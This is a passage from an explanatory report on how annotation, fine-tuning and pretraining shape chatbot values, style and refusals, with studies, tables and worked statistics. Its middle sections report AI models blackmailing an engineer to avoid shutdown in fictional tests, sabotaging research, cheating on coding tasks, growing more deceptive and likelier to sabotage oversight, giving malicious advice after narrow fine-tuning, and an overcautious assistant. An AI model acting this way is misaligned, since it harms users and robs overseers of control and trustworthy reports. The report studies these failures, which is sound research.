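| Split evenly | Matches the annotators | 75% | 25% |
| Split evenly | Slightly biased | 89% | 11% |
| 60% choose independence | Matches the annotators | 99% | 95% |
| 60% choose independence | Slightly biased | over 99% | 88% |

When annotators split evenly, the models keep their original preferences, and a small inherited bias makes those preferences stronger. A 60% majority of annotators overrides nearly all of this effect. Real training doesn't fully reach the formula's solution, but the calculation suggests that pretraining matters most on questions where annotators disagree or never had to choose.

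### Example answers set a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through post-training to see when the opinions in their answers changed. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

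Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning. A Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often than before. The increase was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of model-generated examples, gave supportive answers 15 points more often and neutral answers hardly more often. Each shift matched the dataset's own leaning. In samples of answers on these topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions the models expressed.

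The team then trained the models on preference data from UltraFeedback, where a model had judged the answers, and from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where crowdworkers had judged them. Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they report that preference training changed the models' stances little or not at all. On climate change, two of the three algorithms they tried on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had done on immigration. On abortion, the shifts were at most 13 points.

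Preference data often has little effect on a model's opinions. A convincing explanation is that in most of the pairs studied, the two answers took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or wording. An annotator choosing between two neutral answers about immigration can't change the model's stance, whatever their own views.

To test this, the team generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the value and one opposing it, and marked the supportive answer as the winner. Direct preference optimization then raised support on immigration by 53 points, while a related algorithm, SimPO, raised it by 15. Standard reinforcement learning with a drift penalty didn't raise it, although a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. The labels were the same each time, so an engineer's choice of algorithm and penalty can determine whether annotators' opinions have any effect.

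Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar result in much larger models. Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's usual example answers, without any later training, and compared them with the released models, which had been through every stage, including reinforcement learning. The models without the later training were about as likely as the released ones to refuse harmless requests, answer harmful ones and cheat on a programming task. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other companies' models.

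Neither study separates pretraining from fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues left that to future work, and Google's two versions shared the same pretraining. The studies also don't show how much human annotators contributed, since models wrote the fine-tuning answers in the first study.

### Why the size of a dataset says little about its effect

Preference datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, and Christian and colleagues give this as one reason the values from pretraining are hard to remove. But small datasets can change a model substantially. In 2023, *LIMA*, a project at Meta, produced a capable assistant by fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its developers concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and need only a little more training to present it well.

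Small datasets can also do broad damage. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated this at OpenAI with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on 6,000 examples of bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, so a developer that relies on a quick check could miss the more harmful errors.

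Six thousand examples can't teach a model everything about being a villain. Wang and colleagues think the model had already learned this in pretraining and the examples brought it out. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour in a model that had been trained on insecure code. Pretraining therefore supplied the persona and fine-tuning determined whether it appeared, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the behaviour to either.

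This doesn't mean that careless annotations will make a chatbot malicious, because the bad advice came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data that people had produced naturally, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. With a mix of right and wrong answers, the result depended on the share that were wrong.

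The most influential examples are also hard to identify in advance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to this kind of misbehaviour. Broadly the same examples were harmful across models, but the most influential ones varied with the model's family and size. A bad answer that has little effect on one model could therefore have a larger effect on its successor.

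### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed a serious fault in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The team compared several sets of AI-written training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

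| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, where the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

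The advice data was the least like the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data written to resemble them, and it did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers also made a large difference. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, and without that last rewrite the rate was 19%, nearly as bad as with no added data.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the original misbehaviour mostly on a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the tests Claude was an agent with tools such as email. They think it fell back on how AIs behave in dramatic stories, which it had learned in pretraining. Two findings support this. The model misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, and it misbehaved less after training on new stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A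 larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had much less success with documents in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which studies midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in settings similar to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that Gemini 3 Flash did acquire chosen traits from documents followed by example chats, and attributes the traits' robustness to the chats.

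Anthropic also considers the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice data having worked. Training on situations similar to the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, and a developer that checked only the tests would not have noticed the lack of improvement in the audits.

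The three companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't rule one another out. But the results make it risky to assume that annotations about one kind of request will affect how a model handles another. For example, a doctor's comparisons of chatbot answers about sertraline may have no effect on an AI agent that orders repeat prescriptions.

### What AI-written answers pass on

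People can shape AI-generated data even when no annotator writes any of it. For the advice data, Claude drafted the dilemmas, answered them and revised its own answers, but people wrote the constitution it followed and the instructions for each step. They also chose Claude Sonnet 4 to do the writing instead of the larger Opus 4, which was more prone to the fault they were trying to remove.

The choice of teacher, the model that writes the example answers, can affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts that had been used to train the open model Olmo. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash picked up two of its odd habits. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes committed blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits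 largely disappeared when other companies' models wrote the answers.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or from Olmo's training data that mentioned a date. Doubts about the date appeared in the student's output when only these prompts had Gemini's answers, but not when only these had the other models' answers. Yet when the researchers deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the doubts remained. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

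Google DeepMind's explanation is that related behaviour in the remaining answers fills the gap. How much Gemini's answers to those 734 prompts contributed therefore depends on the alternative. Deleting them barely changed the habit, while replacing them with another model's answers removed nearly all of it. A developer that tests annotations only by deleting them could wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

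Students differed from their teachers in some ways, though. They doubted the date less often than their teachers did but committed blackmail more often. A third trait, becoming upset after repeated criticism, depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

Human preferences can pass to a student in the same way. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer medical answers that open with sympathy, and reinforcement learning leads the model to open that way 98% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. A second model trained on those answers learns to do so at close to the same rate, even though its developer never hired an annotator. Its training data contains very few of the plain openings that the other 40% preferred.

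A judge model can also pass on annotators' preferences. If it learned from comparisons in which annotators rewarded long answers, it will reward long answers from every model it is used to train. The annotators still contributed to those models, but their contribution is hard to see because the later developer's records would list only a judge.

This also complicates Google's finding about reinforcement learning. Example answers may come from a teacher model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If the teacher learned when to refuse at that stage, the student can learn it from the answers alone. Reinforcement learning, along with any human comparisons behind it, would then look unnecessary for the student even though it had shaped the teacher.

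### AI feedback compared with human feedback

AI feedback often matches or beats human feedback on average scores. In the experiments described earlier, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards did better than human safety labels. *Value Drifts* found that models' stances on abortion hardly changed, whether the comparisons came from AI or humans.

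Kutasov and colleagues also compared two ways of filtering their first training set. An AI judge told to remove misbehaviour reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. The preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF did worse as a filter, and the team thinks it was poorly calibrated on how an AI agent should behave. A reward model trained on comparisons has to generalise from old situations to new ones, which written instructions can cover explicitly. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic had used AI judgements in its preference data since at least Claude 2, and the preference model's failure therefore can't be put down to human annotators alone.

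Models can also design the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed methods and data to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Twenty-eight experienced researchers tried the same task for up to eight hours each, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. Eight hours is short for a research project, but the comparison suggests that people no longer have to design the data for a well-defined fault. They still have to define the fault, because the agents were improving scores on public benchmarks, which depend on someone's decision about what counts as sycophancy.

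The two kinds of feedback can also produce different models that score equally. AI judges tend to agree with one another, and three chatbots in an earlier study chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did. A medical benchmark wouldn't detect this. If an AI judge matches human annotators, that may be because it learned from similar people. A developer then doesn't have to pay to ask them again, at least on questions where the earlier answers still apply.

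### What a program can check

Mathematics and code reduce the need for human judgement much further, because a program can supply the reward. Nobody has to compare answers, write a rubric or grade the result, so annotators' taste or tiredness can't affect the score. There is also no need for a judge model, which might have inherited someone's preferences.

People still choose or write many of the problems and tests, and they decide what the tests leave out. Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates a safe dose, and the tests cover only adults. The model can get full marks with code that is dangerous for children. It might also write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected numbers without calculating anything. A pharmacist who wrote the tests would influence the model without judging any of its answers.

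Automatic rewards can affect a model's norms too. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers are adding new kinds of training tasks so quickly that developers can't assume the usual chat-based safety data will still generalise as well as it did. As automatic checking expands, annotations about honesty and harm may have to cover many more situations.

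For each kind of behaviour, the table lists the main source that the evidence best supports. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and most of that evidence comes from small models or from developers' tests of their own products.

| Behaviour | Best-supported main source | What annotators can still change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Pretraining | Whether the model uses what it knows, and corrections in specialist fields | Fairly strong for general knowledge |
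| Style | Post-training, through both example answers and comparisons | Length, tone and layout, since preference pairs differ mostly in these | Strong that post-training changes style, weaker that annotators' own tastes are the cause |
| Refusals | Example answers that follow a written policy | The policy's wording and its application to borderline cases | Fairly strong for Gemini, moderate for other models |
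| Values | Pretraining for the defaults, example answers for stances on particular topics | A good deal if the answers they compare differ in values, otherwise little | Moderate, with conflicting results on how far training carries over |
| Task skill | Pretraining, plus reinforcement learning where a program can check the result | The choice of tasks, tests and rubrics | Moderate for mathematics and code, weak for work that needs human judgement |

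## Do AI researchers misjudge annotation, and why?

Annotation seems to matter a lot for some behaviours and very little for others, so researchers could easily give it too little credit or too much. To show that they misjudge it, someone would have to ask them how much they think it contributes and compare their answers with measurements. None of the studies below did this. They record what practitioners struggle with, what researchers write about labelling in their papers, and what companies disclose, all of which is only indirect evidence of what people believe.

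### Data problems that compound

The best-known evidence comes from Google. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, the United States and four African countries. The title quotes one of them, who worked on healthcare in India. 92% of them described at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later in the project, and 45% described two or more.

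A wildlife project in India went through a cascade like this:

1. The team trained a model to predict where poachers would strike.
2. Most poaching attacks were missing from the training data, but the team didn't know enough about poaching to notice.
3. The team deployed the model, and patrollers objected that its predictions were wrong.
4. The team worked with the patrollers and discovered the missing attacks.

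If the patrollers had trusted the model, they might have patrolled some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a gap like this, because developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same dataset. Suppose poachers attack 40 times near roads and 60 times deep in the forest, and the records include 35 of the attacks near roads but five of those in the forest. A model that always predicts roads correctly locates 35 of the 40 recorded attacks, or 88%, but only 40 of all 100 attacks. Tests of a reward model have the same weakness if they use only comparisons by the annotators who supplied its training data.

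The 92% figure doesn't measure how people judge annotation, because the interviewees were describing their own projects. The team found some of them through personal contacts and referrals. All the interviewees worked on applications where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer detection, and the interviews took place in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The most common kind of cascade, which 55% reported, came from contact with the physical world. For example, a traffic camera might shift in the wind, which has little to do with annotators.

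Cascades from conflicting rewards bear more directly on whether and why researchers misjudge annotation. One founder quoted a health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month no matter how carefully they recorded data, and who eventually stopped trying. About a third of the interviewees reported a cascade of this kind, including 8 of the 14 in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States.

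The interviewees knew that data quality mattered, but complained that clients, funders and employers wouldn't give them the money or time for it. The study is therefore better evidence that institutions reward data work too little than that the people building models misjudge it.

### What researchers leave out of their papers

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, read 164 papers on classifying Twitter posts. For 74 of them, people had labelled new data. The table shows how often those 74 papers left out basic facts about the labelling.

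| Information | Papers without it |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the data | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| How many annotators there were | 33 of 74 (45%) |
| Whether several annotators labelled the same posts | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| What instructions annotators had, if any | 35 of 74 (47%) |
| Whether annotators had any training | 63 of 74 (85%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| What crowdworkers earned | 11 of the 11 that used them |

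The figure for training looks worse than it is, because Geiger and colleagues counted only training in which annotators could ask questions or get feedback, and they thought many of the tasks didn't need that kind of training. Missing instructions are more serious, because readers can't tell what the labels mean without them.

A follow-up study, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), sampled 200 papers from many more disciplines, including medicine, linguistics and physics. Of the 141 that presented a new classifier, 39 didn't make clear whether people had made the labels, although the context suggested they had. Such details are also easy to overlook. Before discussing their answers, the study's readers all agreed on only 48% of judgements on average, and they usually disagreed because someone had missed a passage. At least four people read each paper,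 so the final counts should be fairly reliable.

Both samples consist mostly of applied work that predates chatbots. Researchers may also omit details to save space or because readers can look them up elsewhere. Still, a quarter of the Twitter papers lacked even a short phrase such as "we labelled the posts ourselves".

### What developers disclose about chatbots

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, for answers to ten questions. The questions covered who chooses a model's objectives, what annotators do, how developers use the resulting data, and how they hire, select and prepare annotators. The table summarises the findings on the last of these.

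| Model family | Early documentation | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Number of annotators, screening, demographics, guidelines | Nothing from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Recruitment, demographics, excerpts from the instructions | A general statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Tests of reading, writing and judgement for people who wrote demonstrations | Nothing |
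| Gemini (Google) | Broad statements about diversity and good practice | Nothing |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

In the early documents, developers usually described in detail what annotators had to compare and how their choices were used in training, but wrote very little about the annotators themselves.

A yearly index of company disclosures shows a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three of these concern annotation: the main sources of new human data, the instructions people received, and their pay, location and protections. They belong to a group of 12 indicators about acquiring data, on which the companies averaged 31%. IBM met all 12, Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek met two each, OpenAI met one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none.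 At least seven of the 13 companies therefore met fewer than three of the 12, and so missed at least one of the annotation indicators.

This problem dates back to at least 2023, when Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues checked whether developers disclosed annotators' wages and found all ten companies opaque about annotation. Disclosure improved in 2024, partly because several companies stated that they used no human labour, so a company can score well on these questions without relying on annotators.

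The average score on the whole index then fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues treat this as a real deterioration, but part of the fall probably comes from a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made others stricter. Companies' willingness to take part is easier to compare. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

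### Why annotation gets overlooked

Researchers have good career reasons to work on models instead of data. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that papers on models bring citations and help people get jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and bring little reward. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) recommends that conferences welcome more empirical work on data and that employers reward staff for collecting, labelling and maintaining it. The interviews are direct testimony about motives, but more than half of the interviewees worked at startups, and none was describing current chatbot research. Researchers do study annotation, too, and Munir and colleagues' review includes hundreds of papers on it.

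Working through vendors may also keep researchers from understanding annotation, but it can't explain most of the gaps in the Twitter papers. Of the 56 papers that identified the annotators, only 11 used crowdworkers, and in 22 the researchers labelled the data themselves. Some of those 22 described the process with little more than "we labeled". Working through vendors probably matters more for commercial chatbots, for which vendors recruit most of the annotators.

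Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) states this view most directly. Four Stanford students met people from Scale AI and from Turkopticon, an organisation run by crowdworkers, and concluded that AI researchers don't always understand or appreciate the complicated pipeline behind annotation. Their evidence is thin, consisting of these meetings and the experience of one of the four, Zach Robertson, then a doctoral student in computer science. Robertson tried annotation for OpenAI and was surprised to earn $100 an hour after reading about contractors who earned $1 to $2. People who know annotation only from press reports can easily misunderstand what it involves.

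Confidentiality is the most convincing explanation for why developers have recently said so little about the annotation behind their chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published useful details in 2022 and 2023, then stopped as competition between them grew. Chalkidis mentions secrecy but gives more weight to other reasons: developers now use their reports to present new capabilities, may have nothing new to add about human feedback, and rely more on models to write and judge answers. Developers can choose to disclose more, as IBM did, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose.

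A company may keep its annotation data secret because it values the data highly, but the secrecy can mislead outsiders. Students and academics learn how chatbots work largely from published papers, and if those papers hardly mention annotators, readers may well conclude that annotators contribute little.

Calling labels "ground truth" discourages people from asking how they were produced. A developer in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that an insurer's past decisions on claims were wrong 10 to 15% of the time, but the model had to learn from them as if they were correct. If the developer also tests the model on those decisions, the model scores better when it repeats the insurer's mistakes. The study's interviewees had little preparation for such problems because their courses had used clean, ready-made datasets.

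Zhu and Rzeszotarski give an example closer to chatbots, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which compares pairs of Reddit replies and treats the one with more votes as preferred. But a user can vote for both replies, so the votes don't record a choice between them. Meta used this dataset, among others, to start training Llama 2's reward models while it collected its own comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also think research priorities are inverted, because researchers work on how to use preferences before checking that people have them. These are good reasons to question labels, but no one has shown that the phrase "ground truth" itself makes researchers careless.

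Even a researcher who cares about annotation would find it hard to judge how much it contributes. Academics often compare algorithms on a shared dataset. If ten teams train the same model on the same 100,000 human comparisons, any differences in their results come from the algorithms or from chance. The comparisons may have improved all ten models enormously, but the experiment can't show this because every team used the same ones. Inside a company, a new version often changes the data, the guidelines and the training method together, as Meta found with its chatbot characters, so the effect of the annotations is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

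This difficulty is probably the most general cause of misjudgement, since it affects even people who have full access to the data and no reason to neglect it. It also makes both overestimates and underestimates likely. But this argument is based on how experiments work, so it doesn't show how wrong researchers' estimates are.

### When paying little attention makes sense

Developers spend billions of dollars a year on annotations, so the people who buy them clearly don't consider them worthless. These buyers may not be the people who write a company's research papers, so a developer can value annotation highly and still hardly mention it in public. But a developer may also buy annotations simply because it fears falling behind.

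Researchers can also have good reasons to work on something other than annotation. *Value Drifts* found that the same preference data had a large or small effect depending on the algorithm, so a researcher could sensibly choose to work on algorithms. Models can also do some of the work of human annotators, and Chalkidis notes that they now generate most of some developers' post-training data.

However, annotation may have helped a lot even if more of it wouldn't. Suppose a developer's first 100,000 human comparisons raise its model's win rate against an older model from 50% to 80%, and the next 100,000 raise it to 81%. The developer has good reason not to buy a third batch, but the comparisons have still added 31 percentage points in total. Researchers who joined the project after the first batch might think they added only one, because they never saw the model without that batch.

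A small effect on the model wouldn't justify treating annotators poorly. Someone who spends a day reading violent text should be properly paid and protected even if the labels make no difference to the model. People who campaign for better conditions sometimes also make claims about annotators' influence on the model, but the argument for fair treatment doesn't depend on those claims.

### When annotators get too much of the credit or blame

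Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models after alignment training tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. Models that had only been through pretraining were closer to people with moderate views and low incomes. The comparison can't show that the annotators' views caused this difference, because it covers everything that happened after pretraining, including the guidelines and example answers. *Value Drifts* found that example answers written by models could shift a chatbot's stance on immigration without any annotator comparing answers.

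The theory that African annotators gave ChatGPT the word "delve" has the same problem. In both cases, people saw that a model resembled some group and concluded, without testing it, that the group had influenced the model. A developer that believed either theory might replace its annotators and find that the new model wrote and argued much like the old one.

Annotators can also get the blame for problems that researchers caused. Zhu and Rzeszotarski discuss SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers encouraged annotators to use their own words, but many questions were simpler and more repetitive than planned. The passages were similar to one another, and annotators had little guidance on how to vary their questions and little reason to do so, which could explain what might look like laziness. Low pay, which the researcher sets, can also make an annotator appear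 careless. Zhu and Rzeszotarski list at least as many kinds of problem that start with researchers as with annotators, though they don't measure how often each occurs.

Critics of the industry can overstate their case too. Chalkidis argues that companies obscure the "immense impact" of human work on their models. The survey documents the secrecy well but doesn't measure the impact. It also describes the annotators in early projects as predominantly based in the United States, but its own figures show that this fits Anthropic's 2022 project and not InstructGPT.

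### Which groups misjudge what

Researchers who reuse labelled datasets probably pay too little attention to how people made the labels. The two studies of published papers support this for applied machine learning up to about 2019, though reporting may have improved since. They don't show whether those researchers underestimate how much the labels affect their models.

In areas such as medicine and conservation, the problem seems to lie more with those who fund and reward the work than with those who build the systems. Sambasivan and colleagues found that builders knew data was important but often lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise what was missing from it. They may therefore value data in general and still misjudge a particular dataset.

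Outside researchers who study chatbots seldom know who the annotators were or what instructions they had, so they can't easily check how much annotation shaped a chatbot. Those interested in algorithms may forget about the annotators, while those interested in bias may attribute too much to them.

The teams that train commercial chatbots have the best information, but they still misjudge what particular kinds of feedback will teach a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew that human feedback mattered, but OpenAI misjudged the effect of the thumbs-up clicks behind GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic misjudged the effect of the safety comparisons behind its overcautious 2022 assistant.

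None of the studies here surveyed those teams. A useful survey would ask about specific effects, such as how much a model's refusals would change if a different group had labelled the same answers, because almost everyone would agree with a general claim such as "data quality matters". Confidentiality agreements would make such a survey difficult, and an anonymous one might attract mainly people with strong opinions.

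## What tests and records would show what the annotations did?

A survey of the teams that train chatbots would show what they believe about annotation. To test those beliefs, a developer has to change the annotations and see whether the model changes.

The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the data from one vendor, country or batch, and compare it with the original. Other methods estimate the result with less compute, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an exact answer requires retraining.

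### Retraining without part of the data

Removing data could change a model no matter who supplied it, so the developer should also train a version with the same amount of data removed at random. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* includes this comparison. Its team fine-tuned a small open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of the model's answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth the team estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The team trained 12 models for each condition.

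Even with that control, removing a vendor's data doesn't isolate the effect of its annotators. If one vendor handled all the questions about medicines, removing its data removes those questions too, and the model's refusals might change even if other vendors' annotators would have given the same labels. To test the annotators, the developer has to keep the prompts and answers and replace the labels. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a similar design for example answers, in which the same 1,600 of 64,000 examples are deleted, given double weight, or rewritten as refusals or as compliant answers. Comparing the resulting models separates the effect of which examples were chosen from the effect of what they teach.

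Tests on whole sources can also find effects that nobody would find by reading individual examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined why the open model OLMo 3 often gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Preference training had raised the rate from 12% to 32%. The preference data came mostly from two AI-generated sources of 125,000 pairs each, so the team trained a separate model on each. One source produced more of this behaviour than the full dataset did, and the other produced less than half of the increase.

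In the worse source, a large model had written every winning answer and a much less sycophantic small model had written every losing one. Swapping the winners and losers cut the rate to 0.6%. Yet the data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy, and removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had little effect. A vendor's annotators could similarly influence a model through many labels, none of which looks wrong on its own.

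### Why an apparent effect can vanish

Suppose a developer removes one vendor's data and the model's refusal rate falls from 12% to 9%. It trained one model with the data and one without, and tested each on 1,000 prompts. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary with other samples of prompts, is

√(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91/1,000) ≈ 0.0137

or 1.37 percentage points. The 3-point fall is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and researchers commonly treat anything above about 2 as a real effect.

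This calculation leaves out the randomness in training. The order of examples and some starting values are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference with n runs per condition is √((1.37² + 2 × 2²)/n). The table assumes the averages stay at 12% and 9% and each run is tested on a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts.

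| Runs per condition | Standard error | Size of the 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ignoring variation between runs | 1.4 points | 2.2 standard errors |
| 1 | 3.1 points | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 points | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.9 points | 3.3 |

With three runs, the developer can't tell whether the vendor's data mattered. The original figure of 2.2 was too high because it measured the difference between two particular models, not between two datasets. Testing on more prompts would hardly help, since even with unlimited prompts, the difference between a single pair of runs would be only about 1.1 standard errors. The averages may also move closer together, because developers tend to repeat tests that gave striking results, and some of those results were due to luck.

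A 2-point standard deviation is realistic for small models. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same recipe differed by up to 4.1 points in how often the model refused political requests, and by up to 8 points for harmless ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

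In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they built five more sets of training data before checking how much scores varied with the random seed alone. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was larger than any data effect they had measured. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect reliably and about 40 to detect one half that size, and they couldn't do that many runs in either case.

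By the same formula, the developer in the refusal example needs 12 runs per condition, or 24 runs for one vendor, to have a 90% chance of detecting a real 3-point effect. Testing six vendors would take 84 runs, even if the developer reused the 12 runs on the full data for every comparison. If a full round of post-training cost $1 million, an illustrative figure, the tests would cost $84 million, which might be more than the developer paid for the annotations.

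### The same items, different annotators or guidelines

A more direct test of whether the choice of annotators matters is to have two groups label the same items, then train a model on each group's labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven open models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each.

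Who the annotators were had small but measurable effects on the models. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', raised the models' emotional awareness by nearly 5 points.

Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, but the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower, so the models didn't simply copy the raters' opinions. When raters approve of most answers, their ratings may change a model less. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and its scores may also fit one group's idea of emotional awareness better than another's. Each participant rated only five answers from a shared pool of 1,761, so the groups didn't judge exactly the same items.

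How the team processed the ratings mattered at least as much. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 8 points more than taking a majority vote. Part of that gap may be due to the amount of data, since a vote turns several ratings into one. Still, a developer that swapped its annotators and changed its voting rule at the same time could easily credit the wrong change.

Guidelines can be tested in the same way, with one group of annotators and two sets of instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators label three similar subsets of preference data. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also saw guidelines and notes on what the task required, the gain was 1.1 points. That suggests better instructions help, but reward models trained on the three subsets before the annotators labelled them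 already differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the 0.7-point gap between the two conditions. Having a separate random group of annotators label the same items under each set of guidelines would avoid this problem.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence estimate approximates how a model would change if a training example were removed. It can be checked by hand on a reward model with only one number to learn. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators preferred answer A to answer B, which gives a score gap of ln(73/27), or 0.995. Each choice of A pulls the gap upward with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Together, the 100 choices resist any change with a stiffness of 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7. The estimated effect of removing one choice of A is the force divided by the stiffness:

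0.27/19.7 ≈ 0.0137

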